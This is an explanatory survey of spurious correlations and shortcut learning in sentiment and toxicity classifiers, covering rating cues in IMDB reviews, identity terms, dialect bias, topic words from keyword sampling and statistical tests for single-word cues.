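# Spurious correlations and planted shortcuts in sentiment and toxicity classification

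## What a shortcut is, and the datasets and models involved

Sentiment classification means deciding whether a text expresses a favourable or unfavourable opinion, and toxicity classification means deciding whether a comment is abusive. Programs learn both tasks from large collections of texts that people have labelled, and they can reach the right answer using features that have little to do with opinion or abuse. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes classifiers for reviews from the film website IMDB that rely on a phrase such as "3 out of 10" and make little use of the rest of the text.

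Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, documented such a classifier. Their method searches for a small edit to a text that reverses the classifier's answer. One review praises the acting and the depth of the characters and ends with the score 7/10. The method changed only the score, to 4/10, and the classifier's answer went from positive to negative. The classifier was right on 95.9% of ordinary test reviews.

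### Why an ordinary test does not reveal the problem

A text classifier takes a text and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative. It receives the text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Developers usually split their labelled texts at random into a training set and a test set. An algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its outputs match the labels in the training set. Accuracy is the share of texts in the test set, which is not used for training, that the classifier labels correctly.

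A random split guards against overfitting, in which a classifier fits peculiarities of the training texts and then fails on new ones. It does not guard against a misleading pattern that runs through the whole collection, because the pattern then appears in both the training and test sets. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on test pictures with the same layout, so such a test cannot show which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed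 that it had learned position.

The limit is easy to state exactly. Let $h$ be the rule that the developers intended, $r$ the rule that the classifier learned, and $D$ the distribution from which both training and test texts come. The two rules can differ in accuracy only on texts where they give different labels, so

$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(r) - \mathrm{acc}_D(h)| \le P_D\big(r(x) \ne h(x)\big).$$

Suppose one in ten reviews quotes a score, and in one in twenty of those the score contradicts the prose. A classifier that follows the score whenever there is one, and otherwise judges perfectly, will disagree with a perfect reader on 0.5% of all reviews. A larger test set from the same source would only measure that 0.5% more precisely. Exposing the rule requires test data from a different distribution. The most severe test is an anti-correlated test set, in which the cue always points to the wrong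 label.

### Cue, spurious correlation and shortcut

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines a spurious correlation using two distributions. Let $f(x)$ equal 1 if the text $x$ has some feature, such as a quoted score, and 0 if it does not. Let $D$ be the distribution behind the training data, and $D^*$ the ideal distribution for the task, which one would like the classifier to learn. If $f(x)$ correlates with the label $y$ in $D$ but not in $D^*$, the correlation is spurious and the feature is a cue. A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by a model from its training data, that relies on a spurious correlation. Bastings and colleagues add that nobody expects the rule to keep working if the data shifts slightly.

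Nobody can sample from $D^*$. As the nearest substitute, Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest having well-trained experts label texts drawn carefully from the distribution on which the classifier will work. This would not settle every case, because $D^*$ also includes a decision about what the task is. On IMDB, a score of 3 out of 10 goes with dislike, so a bigger or cleaner sample of reviews would preserve the link. Pezeshkpour and colleagues count it as an artifact because they take the task to be inferring opinion from free text that does not state the answer. A company that only wants to sort IMDB reviews could reasonably let its classifier use the scores. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution depends on who is judging, though people often have clear expectations. The expectation is very clear for toxicity, because a comment does not become abusive by containing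 the word "gay" or "Muslim", however often those words appear in abusive comments in a given collection.

Three claims about shortcuts need different evidence: that a cue exists in the data, that a model uses it, and that it determined a particular prediction. People often conflate these claims when discussing shortcuts.

The existence of a cue is a fact about texts and labels, and counting can establish it before anyone trains a model. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, counted with pointwise mutual information,

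$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{class}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{class})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{class})},$$

which is zero when word and class are independent and grows as the word becomes more typical of the class. If half of all reviews are negative but 95% of those with "3/10" are, the value is log 1.9, or about 0.64 with natural logarithms. A high value alone does not show that the link is spurious, since "awful" would score high too. That judgement needs $D^*$.

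Testing whether a model uses the cue requires examining its outputs over many inputs, for instance by changing the cue while keeping the rest of the text fixed. Counting how often the cue appears in the training data is not enough, because two models trained on the same data may learn different cues.

A model may rely on scores in general and still label a particular review by its prose. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues inverted the scores in 100 IMDB reviews, about a third of their classifier's predictions flipped, so most did not depend on the direction of the score. Ross and colleagues wrote only that the classifier "may ignore" the content when a score is present. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, a blog post by Filippova and Ebert (2022) on the work of Bastings and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that "7 out of 10" alone is enough for a positive prediction, even if someone rewrites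 the rest of the review to be negative. That is true of some reviews and some classifiers, but not in general.

### Where the term comes from

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues proposed "shortcut learning" as a common term for problems that earlier work had described as dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. They also compared it to a case from animal psychology in which rats seemed to tell subtle colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. Most of their examples come from image recognition. In one, a network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there.

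Language researchers were already using the word "shortcut" in 2018, when Gururangan and colleagues wrote of models that exploit "shortcuts in the data". They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). A simple classifier correctly labeled about 67% of one standard dataset and 53% of another without seeing the premise, while always guessing the most common label would get roughly a third right. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the correct label, such as negation words in contradictions. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested four models that scored well on the standard test, using sentence pairs that share their words but differ in meaning. On pairs where the rule "same words, therefore implied" gives the wrong answer, accuracy was below 10% in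 most cases, compared with 50% for chance. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also beat the guessing baseline from the hypothesis alone when language models, rather than crowd workers, wrote the hypotheses.

### The datasets

Much research on sentiment and toxicity uses the same few English datasets. They differ in text length, class balance and where their labels come from, and each difference affects how visible a shortcut is.

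**SST-2** is the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Its texts are single sentences from film reviews, which Potts, in *Supervised sentiment analysis*, traces to Rotten Tomatoes. The full treebank has 11,855 sentences, broken down into 215,154 phrases with three human judgements each, according to its Hugging Face dataset card. The two-label version drops the neutral sentences, leaving 9,613 that average about 20 tokens, according to IEEE DataPort's *movie reviews;Stanford Sentiment Treebank*. Positive and negative labels are roughly balanced. Some distributed copies also contain the phrases, so a classifier may train on fragments as short as "funny yet", labelled positive.

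**IMDB** consists of whole reviews, averaging about 230 tokens each. There are 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing, half of them positive. The labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings, not from annotators. According to the readme file in Hugging Face's *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, a review is negative if its writer gave the film 4 stars or fewer out of 10 and positive if they gave it 7 or more. Reviews with ratings in between are left out. A review that quotes its own star rating therefore contains its label. If the text disagrees with the rating, the label still follows the rating, and a classifier scores better on the test by doing the same. The people who compiled the dataset made sure that no film appears in both the training and test sets, so that a classifier gains nothing by memorising that reviews with a certain character's name are positive. However, quoted ratings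 remain in both sets.

**Wikipedia Toxicity** contains comments from the discussion pages behind Wikipedia articles and user profiles. Bastings and colleagues use a version in which 9% of comments are toxic and comment length varies widely, and they cite *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) as its source. For that paper, about ten crowd workers judged each of 115,737 comments, at first for personal attacks, a narrower category than toxicity. Only 0.9% of comments in a random sample were attacks, too few to train on, so the researchers deliberately overrepresented attacks by adding comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for attacking others. This raised the share to 11.7%. The labels are also less certain than star ratings, because agreement between the workers was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

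Class imbalance makes accuracy hard to interpret. When 9% of comments are toxic, a classifier that labels every comment harmless is 91% accurate. A single abusive phrase makes a long comment toxic, whereas a film review's label depends on its dominant opinion. A classifier that reacts to one or two words is therefore closer to the intended rule in toxicity detection than in film reviews.

**Civil Comments** is the largest of the four. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released it in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). It contains nearly 2 million online comments, a minority of them toxic. They define a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would make someone want to leave the conversation. For 450,000 of the comments, annotators also recorded which identities the text mentions, such as a religion or a sexual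 orientation. Researchers can use these annotations to find differences that overall accuracy would hide, for example by comparing a classifier's results on harmless comments that mention Muslims and harmless comments that do not.

### The models

The classifiers in the studies from 2018 to 2022 share their first and last steps. They first convert each token into an embedding, a list of typically a few hundred numbers that represents the token. In the last step, they compute a logit, a single unbounded number for a label, and convert it into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a logit of 2 gives about 88%.

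A gradient measures how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, to adjust those weights so that the error falls. Many explanation tools instead use the gradient of the logit with respect to one input token's embedding to estimate how sensitive the answer is to that token.

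An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time and updates a running summary. Learned gates control what enters the summary and what drops out. Bastings and colleagues used a version that processes the text in both directions and starts from pretrained embeddings, but learns the classification task only from the labelled examples.

BERT, which Google published in 2018, is a transformer, a network that processes all tokens in parallel instead of keeping a running summary. It connects the tokens through attention heads. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over all the tokens in the text and forms a weighted average of their representations. The standard small BERT has twelve layers with twelve heads each. Its developers first trained it to fill in hidden words in a large body of unlabelled text. To fine-tune it for a task, researchers add a small output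 layer and continue training on labelled examples. Bastings and colleagues measured 93.1% accuracy for BERT on SST-2, compared with 87.8% for the LSTM. On Wikipedia Toxicity, BERT reached 93.2% and the LSTM 92.5%.

Decoder language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 and the much larger models behind today's chat assistants, are also transformers, but each attention head draws only on earlier tokens, and the model is trained to predict the next one. Researchers can fine-tune a decoder the same way they fine-tune BERT. With the larger models, they can also ask for the sentiment in words, sometimes after giving a few worked examples, and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. This second method uses no labelled training set for the task, so the model can learn to rely on a cue only from the worked examples or from its earlier training.

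## Superficial cues found in sentiment and toxicity data

The best-known cues in sentiment and toxicity data arose by accident. Some come from writers' habits, such as repeating a star rating at the end of a review. Others come from how researchers collected the texts or how annotators judged them. Collecting a new sample can remove a cue that the original sampling created, but not one that reflects how people write.

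### Ratings in film reviews

Ross and colleagues began to suspect the rating cue while reading their method's edits to IMDB reviews. To check, they took the 902 edits, out of 5,000 reviews tested, that changed at most 5% of a review's words, and looked for tokens that were removed or inserted more often than token frequency would predict. When the edits turned a positive prediction negative, the tokens they removed most disproportionately were "10/10", "8/10", "7/10", "9" and "enjoyable". For edits in the other direction, the list included "4/10", "4", "horrible" and "ridiculous". The classifier was therefore sensitive to scores as well as to words that openly express an opinion. This ranking does not measure how many predictions depend on the score.

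Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested how much a sentiment classifier relied on the numerical ratings in reviews by changing the ratings in 100 test reviews in three ways. The classifier was a BERT model fine-tuned on 5,000 other reviews. Deleting the ratings changed 9% of its predictions, subtracting each rating from 10 (so that a 1 became a 9) changed 34%, and writing 1 into every positive review and 10 into every negative one changed 38%. With 100 reviews, the margin of error on the 34% is about nine percentage points either way, so the last two changes may not differ in their effect.

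The gap between 9% and 34% is too large to be chance. It arises because the score and the prose agree in most reviews, so the prose still leads to the same answer when the score is deleted. When the two conflicted, the classifier's prediction matched the score about a third of the time. Tests that only delete the score therefore underestimate how much the classifier relies on it.

### Names of directors, actors and singers

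In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a classifier with one coefficient per word on 10,662 sentences from film reviews. Each coefficient raises or lowers the probability of a positive label when its word occurs. "Spielberg" and "animated" had large positive coefficients, as did "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". "Seagal", the surname of an actor known mostly for martial-arts films, lowered the probability of a positive label more than "failure" did.

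To find out how common such words are, two annotators judged whether words with large coefficients should, all else being equal, help determine the label. They agreed on about 96% of the words. They judged 90 of 264 words from the film reviews to be spurious, and 119 of 219 from reviews in Amazon's Kindle store. For toxicity, they looked only at words that pointed towards the toxic label, and judged 40 of 113 from Wikipedia comments and 72 of 117 from tweets to be spurious. These shares are for a classifier that ignores word order and context. BERT uses both and may rely on such words less.

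Wang and Culotta also estimated how spurious words affect performance. They split test sentences into those where a spurious word points to the wrong label, such as a negative sentence containing "Spielberg", and those where it points to the right one. They measured performance on each group by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive text above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Removing the spurious words from the film classifier raised the AUC by up to 20% in the first group and lowered it by about 20% in the second. Because the second group is larger, overall accuracy fell, and a developer who looked only at that figure would have restored the spurious words.

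Spielberg's name can become a cue for positive sentiment because his films tend to get good reviews. The IMDB dataset doesn't put the same film in both the training and test sets, but this doesn't prevent the problem because a director's other films can appear in both. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) describes how differences between reviewers can also turn a name into a cue. If fans of romantic comedies rate all films higher than horror fans do, an actor associated with romantic comedies will be correlated with high ratings even if those films are no better. The actor's name is then a clue to who wrote the review, and changing "Adam Sandler" to "Hugh Grant" can change the predicted rating.

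Names affect toxicity scores too. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) compares scores for the sentence "I hate" followed by a singer's name. On a scale from 0 to 1, the toxicity score was 0.90 for Justin Timberlake, 0.80 for Katy Perry, 0.74 for Taylor Swift and 0.69 for Rihanna. On a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, however, Rihanna's sentence was the most negative of the four, at −0.60, and Katy Perry's the least, at −0.10. The same name can therefore shift two models' scores in different directions, though four sentences are too few to show how often this happens.

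### Identity terms in toxic comments

Early toxicity classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". To find out why, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each occurred in toxic comments and in all 127,820 training comments. Some of their figures follow, with the ratio of the two frequencies added.

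| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 6.0 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5.0 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4.0 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 2.5 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2.0 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 1.3 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1.0 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |

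The ratio is the quantity inside the logarithm of the pointwise mutual information. Multiplied by the toxic share of all comments, it gives the toxic share of comments with the term:

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{term}) = \frac{P(\text{term} \mid \text{toxic})}{P(\text{term})} \times P(\text{toxic}).$$

About 9.6% of all comments are toxic, so roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" are toxic. On this dataset, labeling every comment that contains the word as toxic would be right more often than wrong. The figures for rarer terms are less reliable because the training data has only about 12,000 toxic comments, and 0.02% of them is two or three comments.

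Dixon and colleagues' classifier had an AUC of 0.960 on the ordinary test set, but that set had the same imbalance as the training data, so they could not use it to measure the resulting bias. They instead built about 77,000 short texts, half of them toxic, by inserting each identity term into the same templates. "I am a … person, ask me anything" should count as harmless with any term, and "… people are gross and universally terrible" as toxic. The share of harmless sentences that the classifier wrongly flagged varied widely between terms.

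Borkan and colleagues measured this in Perspective, a public toxicity-scoring service from Jigsaw, a unit of Alphabet. They calculated how often a harmless sentence with a given term scored lower than a toxic sentence without it. In the first version of the service, the figure was 0.43 for "homosexual", 0.57 for "gay" and 0.67 for "lesbian", where 0.5 is chance. It was 0.96 for "heterosexual" and 1.0 for "straight". Among sentences that all contained "homosexual", though, the same classifier ranked toxic sentences above harmless ones 98% of the time. The word raised the scores of both, so no single cut-off worked for every group. After Jigsaw added harmless texts with the affected terms to the training data, the figure rose to 0.91 for "homosexual" and 0.84 for "gay".

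The bias was larger on real comments than on artificial template sentences. In the Civil Comments data, 8.0% of all comments are toxic. The share is 13.7% for comments that mention women, 15.0% for men, 21.3% for transgender people, 22.8% for heterosexual people and 28.4% for homosexual people. The share for heterosexual people is almost three times the average, although in the Wikipedia data the word "heterosexual" was slightly rarer in toxic comments than elsewhere. Annotators marked the identities in Civil Comments by reading the comments, so these figures also cover phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a word list would miss.

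Borkan and colleagues suggest that such imbalances could come from who takes part in online discussions, the biases of the people labelling the comments, or the choice of comments to label. Some of the imbalance must come from what people write, since they do attack these groups. The harmless comments can also be unrepresentative. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) used topic modelling, which groups texts by the words they share, to show that harmless comments in the Wikipedia data lean towards topics specific to Wikipedia. A classifier trained on this data can learn that talk about Wikipedia is safe, which is of little use on other sites.

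### Dialect and the people who label

Dialect can be a cue even when a text names no group. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not exclusive to them. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand the second sentence as equally harmless.

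For a larger test, Sap and colleagues used two tweet datasets, Davidson (about 25,000 tweets) and Founta (about 100,000). Few Twitter users state their race, so the team estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the places those tweets came from. The probability of African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson data and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta data. The team then trained an LSTM classifier on each dataset and counted its errors separately for each dialect.

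| Training data | Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Wrongly labelled "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | Wrongly labelled harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta | Wrongly labelled "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta | Wrongly labelled harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Both kinds of error disadvantage speakers of African American English. The classifiers flag their harmless tweets far more often and overlook other people's abuse. Accuracy does not reveal this bias in the Davidson data, where it was higher for African American English (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%). So many tweets in the dialect are labeled "offensive" that a classifier inclined to choose that label is usually right.

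The Davidson researchers found their tweets by starting from 1,000 terms in an online database of hate speech, so the 46.3% does not apply to everyday tweets. When Sap and colleagues ran the classifier on a large collection of tweets not selected for abuse, it still gave tweets in African American English a higher average probability of being "offensive" (38.7%) than tweets in white-aligned English (18.5%). The gap was smaller in a third collection, where users had reported their own race, with averages of 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors.

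To test how much of this came from the annotators, Sap and colleagues had crowd workers relabel 1,351 tweets, with five judgements for each. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and instructions to treat it as a hint about the author's race, and a third was prompted to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the text said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. The share fell to 33.1% with the dialect information and 30.1% with the prompt about race. Only the prompt about race made a significant difference to whether workers said they were offended themselves.

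The experiment shows that the labels depend on what annotators know about the speaker, but it does not prove that the lower figures are correct. Three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. If the original labels were too harsh, the error rates in the table understate the problem, because when annotators called a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier agrees, its prediction counts as correct.

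### Topic words from keyword searches

Abuse is rare, with estimates for Twitter ranging from 0.1% to 3% of tweets, so a random sample contains mostly harmless text. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, distinguish two ways to address this. Boosted random sampling adds abusive posts to a random sample, as with the Wikipedia comments by blocked users. Biased topic sampling concentrates on subjects known to attract abuse.

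Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined how the choice of topics affected the Waseem dataset, then the most widely used collection for detecting abuse. Its creators gathered about 16,000 tweets by searching for words likely to occur with abuse. Many of the tweets are about women in sport, particularly whether women should commentate on football. The four words most typical of the abusive tweets, by pointwise mutual information, are "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". In the Founta dataset, which also comes from Twitter but is close to a random sample, the corresponding words are swear words, insults and slurs.

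Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the Waseem data and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were. They also removed 25 topic words, chosen by hand from the 100 words most typical of abuse, and trained the classifier again. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that are abusive with the share of abusive posts that get flagged, fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 original search words instead lowered it to 76.3. Either set is a tiny part of the vocabulary, and there are probably more such words beyond the first 100.

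The effect on other datasets was larger. The classifier trained on the Waseem data scored between 53 and 62 on five other datasets, while one trained on the Founta data scored 84.7 on Wikipedia comments. Part of such a drop may come from differences in what annotators count as abuse, even though Wiegand and colleagues merged all subtypes into one category to limit this. The football test avoids this problem because the researchers read those tweets themselves.

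Other collections had similar problems. In one, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts, and "Hollywood" and "CBS" were among the most predictive words because many posts repeated the claim that Jews control the American media. In another, common Arabic first names were correlated with abuse. Authorship was also a cue in the Waseem data. One account wrote 99% of the racist tweets and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones, so a classifier could score well by recognising the style and favourite subjects of these three accounts.

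### Punctuation and common words

Pezeshkpour and colleagues found smaller, previously unreported cues in the Davidson tweets. They trained BERT on 5,000 of the tweets and used explanation tools to list the tokens that mattered most in its mistakes, leaving out words from a hate-speech lexicon. The list included "@", "!", "you", "the", "white" and "trash". They then replaced each token with BERT's mask symbol in the tweets that contained it and counted how often the prediction changed.

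Hiding "white" changed 33.3% of predictions, "you" 13.6%, "the" 12.7%, "@" 10.5% and "!" 7.6%. Hiding a random token changed 1.8%, so disruption of the text alone is unlikely to explain the effect, although a random token often carries little weight in any sentence.

Some of these are clearer examples of superficial cues than others. "The" has no plausible connection with abuse. "White trash" is an insult, so hiding half of it could rightly change the prediction. "You" and "@" often show that the writer is addressing someone, which is usual in a personal attack. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report that predictions changed but not in which direction, so their figures can't be used to distinguish reasonable uses of these tokens from unreasonable ones.

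### The dispute over what counts as spurious

Football vocabulary is easy to classify as a spurious cue because no one believes that mentioning a commentator is abusive. Ratings and identity terms are harder to classify, and two common tests give different results for them. Pezeshkpour and colleagues compare correlations in the training data with those in an ideal sample of the task. Wang and Culotta's annotators judged whether substituting the word, with the rest of the text unchanged, should affect the label.

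A quoted rating is evidence of sentiment. Someone who writes 3/10 under a review has stated an overall verdict, and a sensible reader would give it more weight than most of the sentences above it. The rating is a spurious cue only if the task is to read opinion from prose, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues assume. This distinction matters to a developer who wants to use the classifier on emails or news comments, because scores are rare there and the IMDB test will overstate how well the classifier works.

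For identity terms, the results of the two tests are reversed. Wang and Culotta point out that words for ethnic groups correlate with toxicity because those groups are often harassed. Even a fair sample of online comments would probably show the same correlation, so it might not be spurious by a strict comparison of correlations. By the substitution test, it is spurious in a sentence like "I am a gay man", which is no more abusive than "I am a tall man". Substitution does not settle every sentence, since some people use "gay" as an insult.

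Substitution is the better test for moderation, because the task is to judge individual comments. If a moderator knows only that a Civil Comments post mentions homosexual people, the chance that it is toxic is 28% instead of 8%. That is a good reason to review the post sooner but a poor reason to remove it, since 72% of such posts are not toxic. A classifier can use the whole comment, so it has little need to rely on the average for comments that mention a group.

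Dixon and colleagues explain that whether the resulting bias harms anyone depends on how a site uses the scores. If the site deletes every comment that scores above a cut-off, people can no longer discuss certain subjects. If moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments with the word "gay" may be published earlier than others. If the site publishes all reviewed comments together, the bias may have no effect on their authors.

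Dialect also raises the question of whose judgement defines toxicity. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and say that checking this would take a deep understanding of social norms. A site that bans all profanity could reasonably treat "ass" as a violation whoever writes it. But toxicity is usually defined as a comment's tendency to drive someone out of a discussion, and speakers of the dialect would not leave over a word they consider ordinary.

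### Newer language models

Most of these measurements come from classifiers built between 2017 and 2021. Many moderation systems now rely on large language models that follow written instructions, and some of them still make the same mistakes with identity terms. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models used as moderators, includes a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as very hard but freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged it as harmful, while Gemma-2-9B did not, which suggests that the mistake is avoidable. All three are small, openly available models from 2024 or earlier, and a single example can't establish how often the mistake happens.

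*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) examined whole topics instead of single words. The researchers had language models write open-ended scenarios, measured which topics the models associated with toxicity, and compared these with the harmless texts the models wrongly flagged. Political themes had the strongest link with false alarms. More advanced models were not always better. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, had sharper stereotypes than weaker models. The study did not change the topic of a text while keeping everything else fixed, so it is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the rating and template tests.

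Commercial moderation services are harder to assess because outsiders cannot inspect their training data. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (January 2025) describes the fairness of closed moderation classifiers as unaddressed by earlier research. It also cites a 2023 finding that Perspective moderated German text more heavily than text in other languages. None of this evidence shows whether the gap between dialects has narrowed since 2019, or whether a quoted 3/10 would override an enthusiastic review in a current model.

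A language model that has never trained on the Davidson tweets did not get its associations from the people who labelled them, so the older explanations do not automatically apply to it. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* suggests two other sources: an uneven mix of topics in the text used for the model's initial training, and later safety training that penalises certain themes too heavily.

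## Why such correlations arise and why training exploits them

Football vocabulary and directors' names became cues because of how people chose or wrote particular texts. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that the problem is more general. In a task that requires understanding language, the paper counts every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious, including the one between "amazing" and positive film reviews. A competent reader judges the whole text, knowing that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence.

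Gardner and colleagues define a competency problem as a task in which no feature alone gives any information about the label. With two labels, each must have a probability of 0.5 given any word in the vocabulary. They accept that a program for sorting reviews benefits from knowing that "amazing" is usually praise, but their standard is for datasets meant to teach or test an understanding of how language expresses sentiment.

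To explain why real datasets miss this standard, they model bias as selective rejection. Suppose someone collects texts from an ideal source, but whenever a negative text contains a certain word, they discard it with probability $r$ and draw another. Of every two texts with the word, one is positive and stays, and the other is negative and stays with probability $1-r$. The positive share is therefore

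$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

With $r = 0$ the share is 50%, and with $r = 0.46$ it is 65%. Nobody collects data this way, but annotators' habits and priming have a similar effect on a dataset. Collecting more texts by the same process makes the deviation from 50% easier to detect but does not remove it. Hiring more annotators helps if their habits differ and cancel out, but not if they share the same habits.

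### A test for single words

Gardner and colleagues test each word by comparing its observed link to a label with what chance would produce. If $n$ texts contain the word, $\hat p$ is the share of them with the label, and $p_0$ is the share expected without bias, then

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

If a word occurs in 200 reviews, 130 of them positive, in a dataset split equally between positive and negative reviews, then $\hat p$ is 0.65 and $p_0$ is 0.5. The numerator is 0.15 and the denominator is about 0.035, so $z$ is about 4.2. For a single word chosen in advance, chance would produce a value this high about once in 90,000 tries.

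Earlier researchers found cues using pointwise mutual information, which does not depend on $n$. With balanced labels it equals $\log(\hat p/p_0)$, so it ranks words by $\hat p$ alone. The two measures can rank the same words in opposite orders, as these invented counts show.

| Reviews with the word | Positive reviews among them | Pointwise mutual information | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
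| 200 | 130 | 0.26 | 4.2 |
| 20,000 | 10,400 | 0.04 | 5.7 |

Researchers who rank words by mutual information need an arbitrary minimum count to exclude words like the one in the first row. The $z$ value needs no such cut-off, but it measures the strength of the evidence for a deviation, not its size. Testing a whole vocabulary also requires a correction for the number of tests. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words from SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, and divided their significance level of 0.01 by that number. This raises the threshold for $z$ to about 5, so the word with 130 positive reviews out of 200 would not pass.

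Many SNLI words did pass, far more than a ranking by mutual information would suggest. They include very common words that lean only slightly towards one label, such as "for" and "to" for neutral sentence pairs and "there" for implied ones. To see whether such slight leans affect a model, Gardner and colleagues gave a fine-tuned model single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest. The high-$z$ words raised the probability of their label more than the low-$z$ words did, by 14.7 percentage points for implied pairs, 12.5 for contradictions and 7.9 for neutral pairs. On RTE, a dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference for implied pairs was 2.2 points. They warn that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

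Without an experiment of this kind, counting cannot show that a model uses a cue. It can also rank an important cue too low. The classifier that Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained on IMDB reviews relied on quoted ratings, but the top five tokens by mutual information included only one number between 1 and 10. The top five by $z$ included none, although ratings did appear in the top ten by $z$. Counts of single words also miss patterns across several words, such as the overlap between two sentences.

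### Objections to the competency argument

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the argument treats "pizza" and "amazing" alike. Both words in "the pizza was amazing" may correlate with positive sentiment, "pizza" because the reviewers happen to like it. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any who would use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

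He illustrates the point with a small artificial grammar in which every sentence names a food, continues with a plain or negated verb, and ends with an adjective. If 80% of pizza sentences are positive and 80% of sushi sentences are negative, the food predicts the label without affecting it. A dataset builder can remove this link by balancing the labels for each food, but adjectives are harder to balance. Suppose one sentence in ten is negated, whatever its sentiment. Then 90% of the sentences with a word like "delicious" are positive, and the rest say that something isn't delicious. The verb and the adjective are both uninformative only if exactly half of all positive and half of all negative sentences use negation. People would have to write "isn't disappointing" as often as "is delicious". Even then, swapping the adjective would reverse the sentiment, so the balanced data wouldn't show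 which words affect the sentiment.

Eisenstein concludes that a correlation between word and label is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation. Deciding which correlated words are spurious requires knowing the task, for instance that the sentiment of a film review should not depend on which actors it names. This is the substitution test from the discussion of identity terms. The test also helps predict which cues will fail on new texts, because word frequencies change between sources much more easily than word meanings do.

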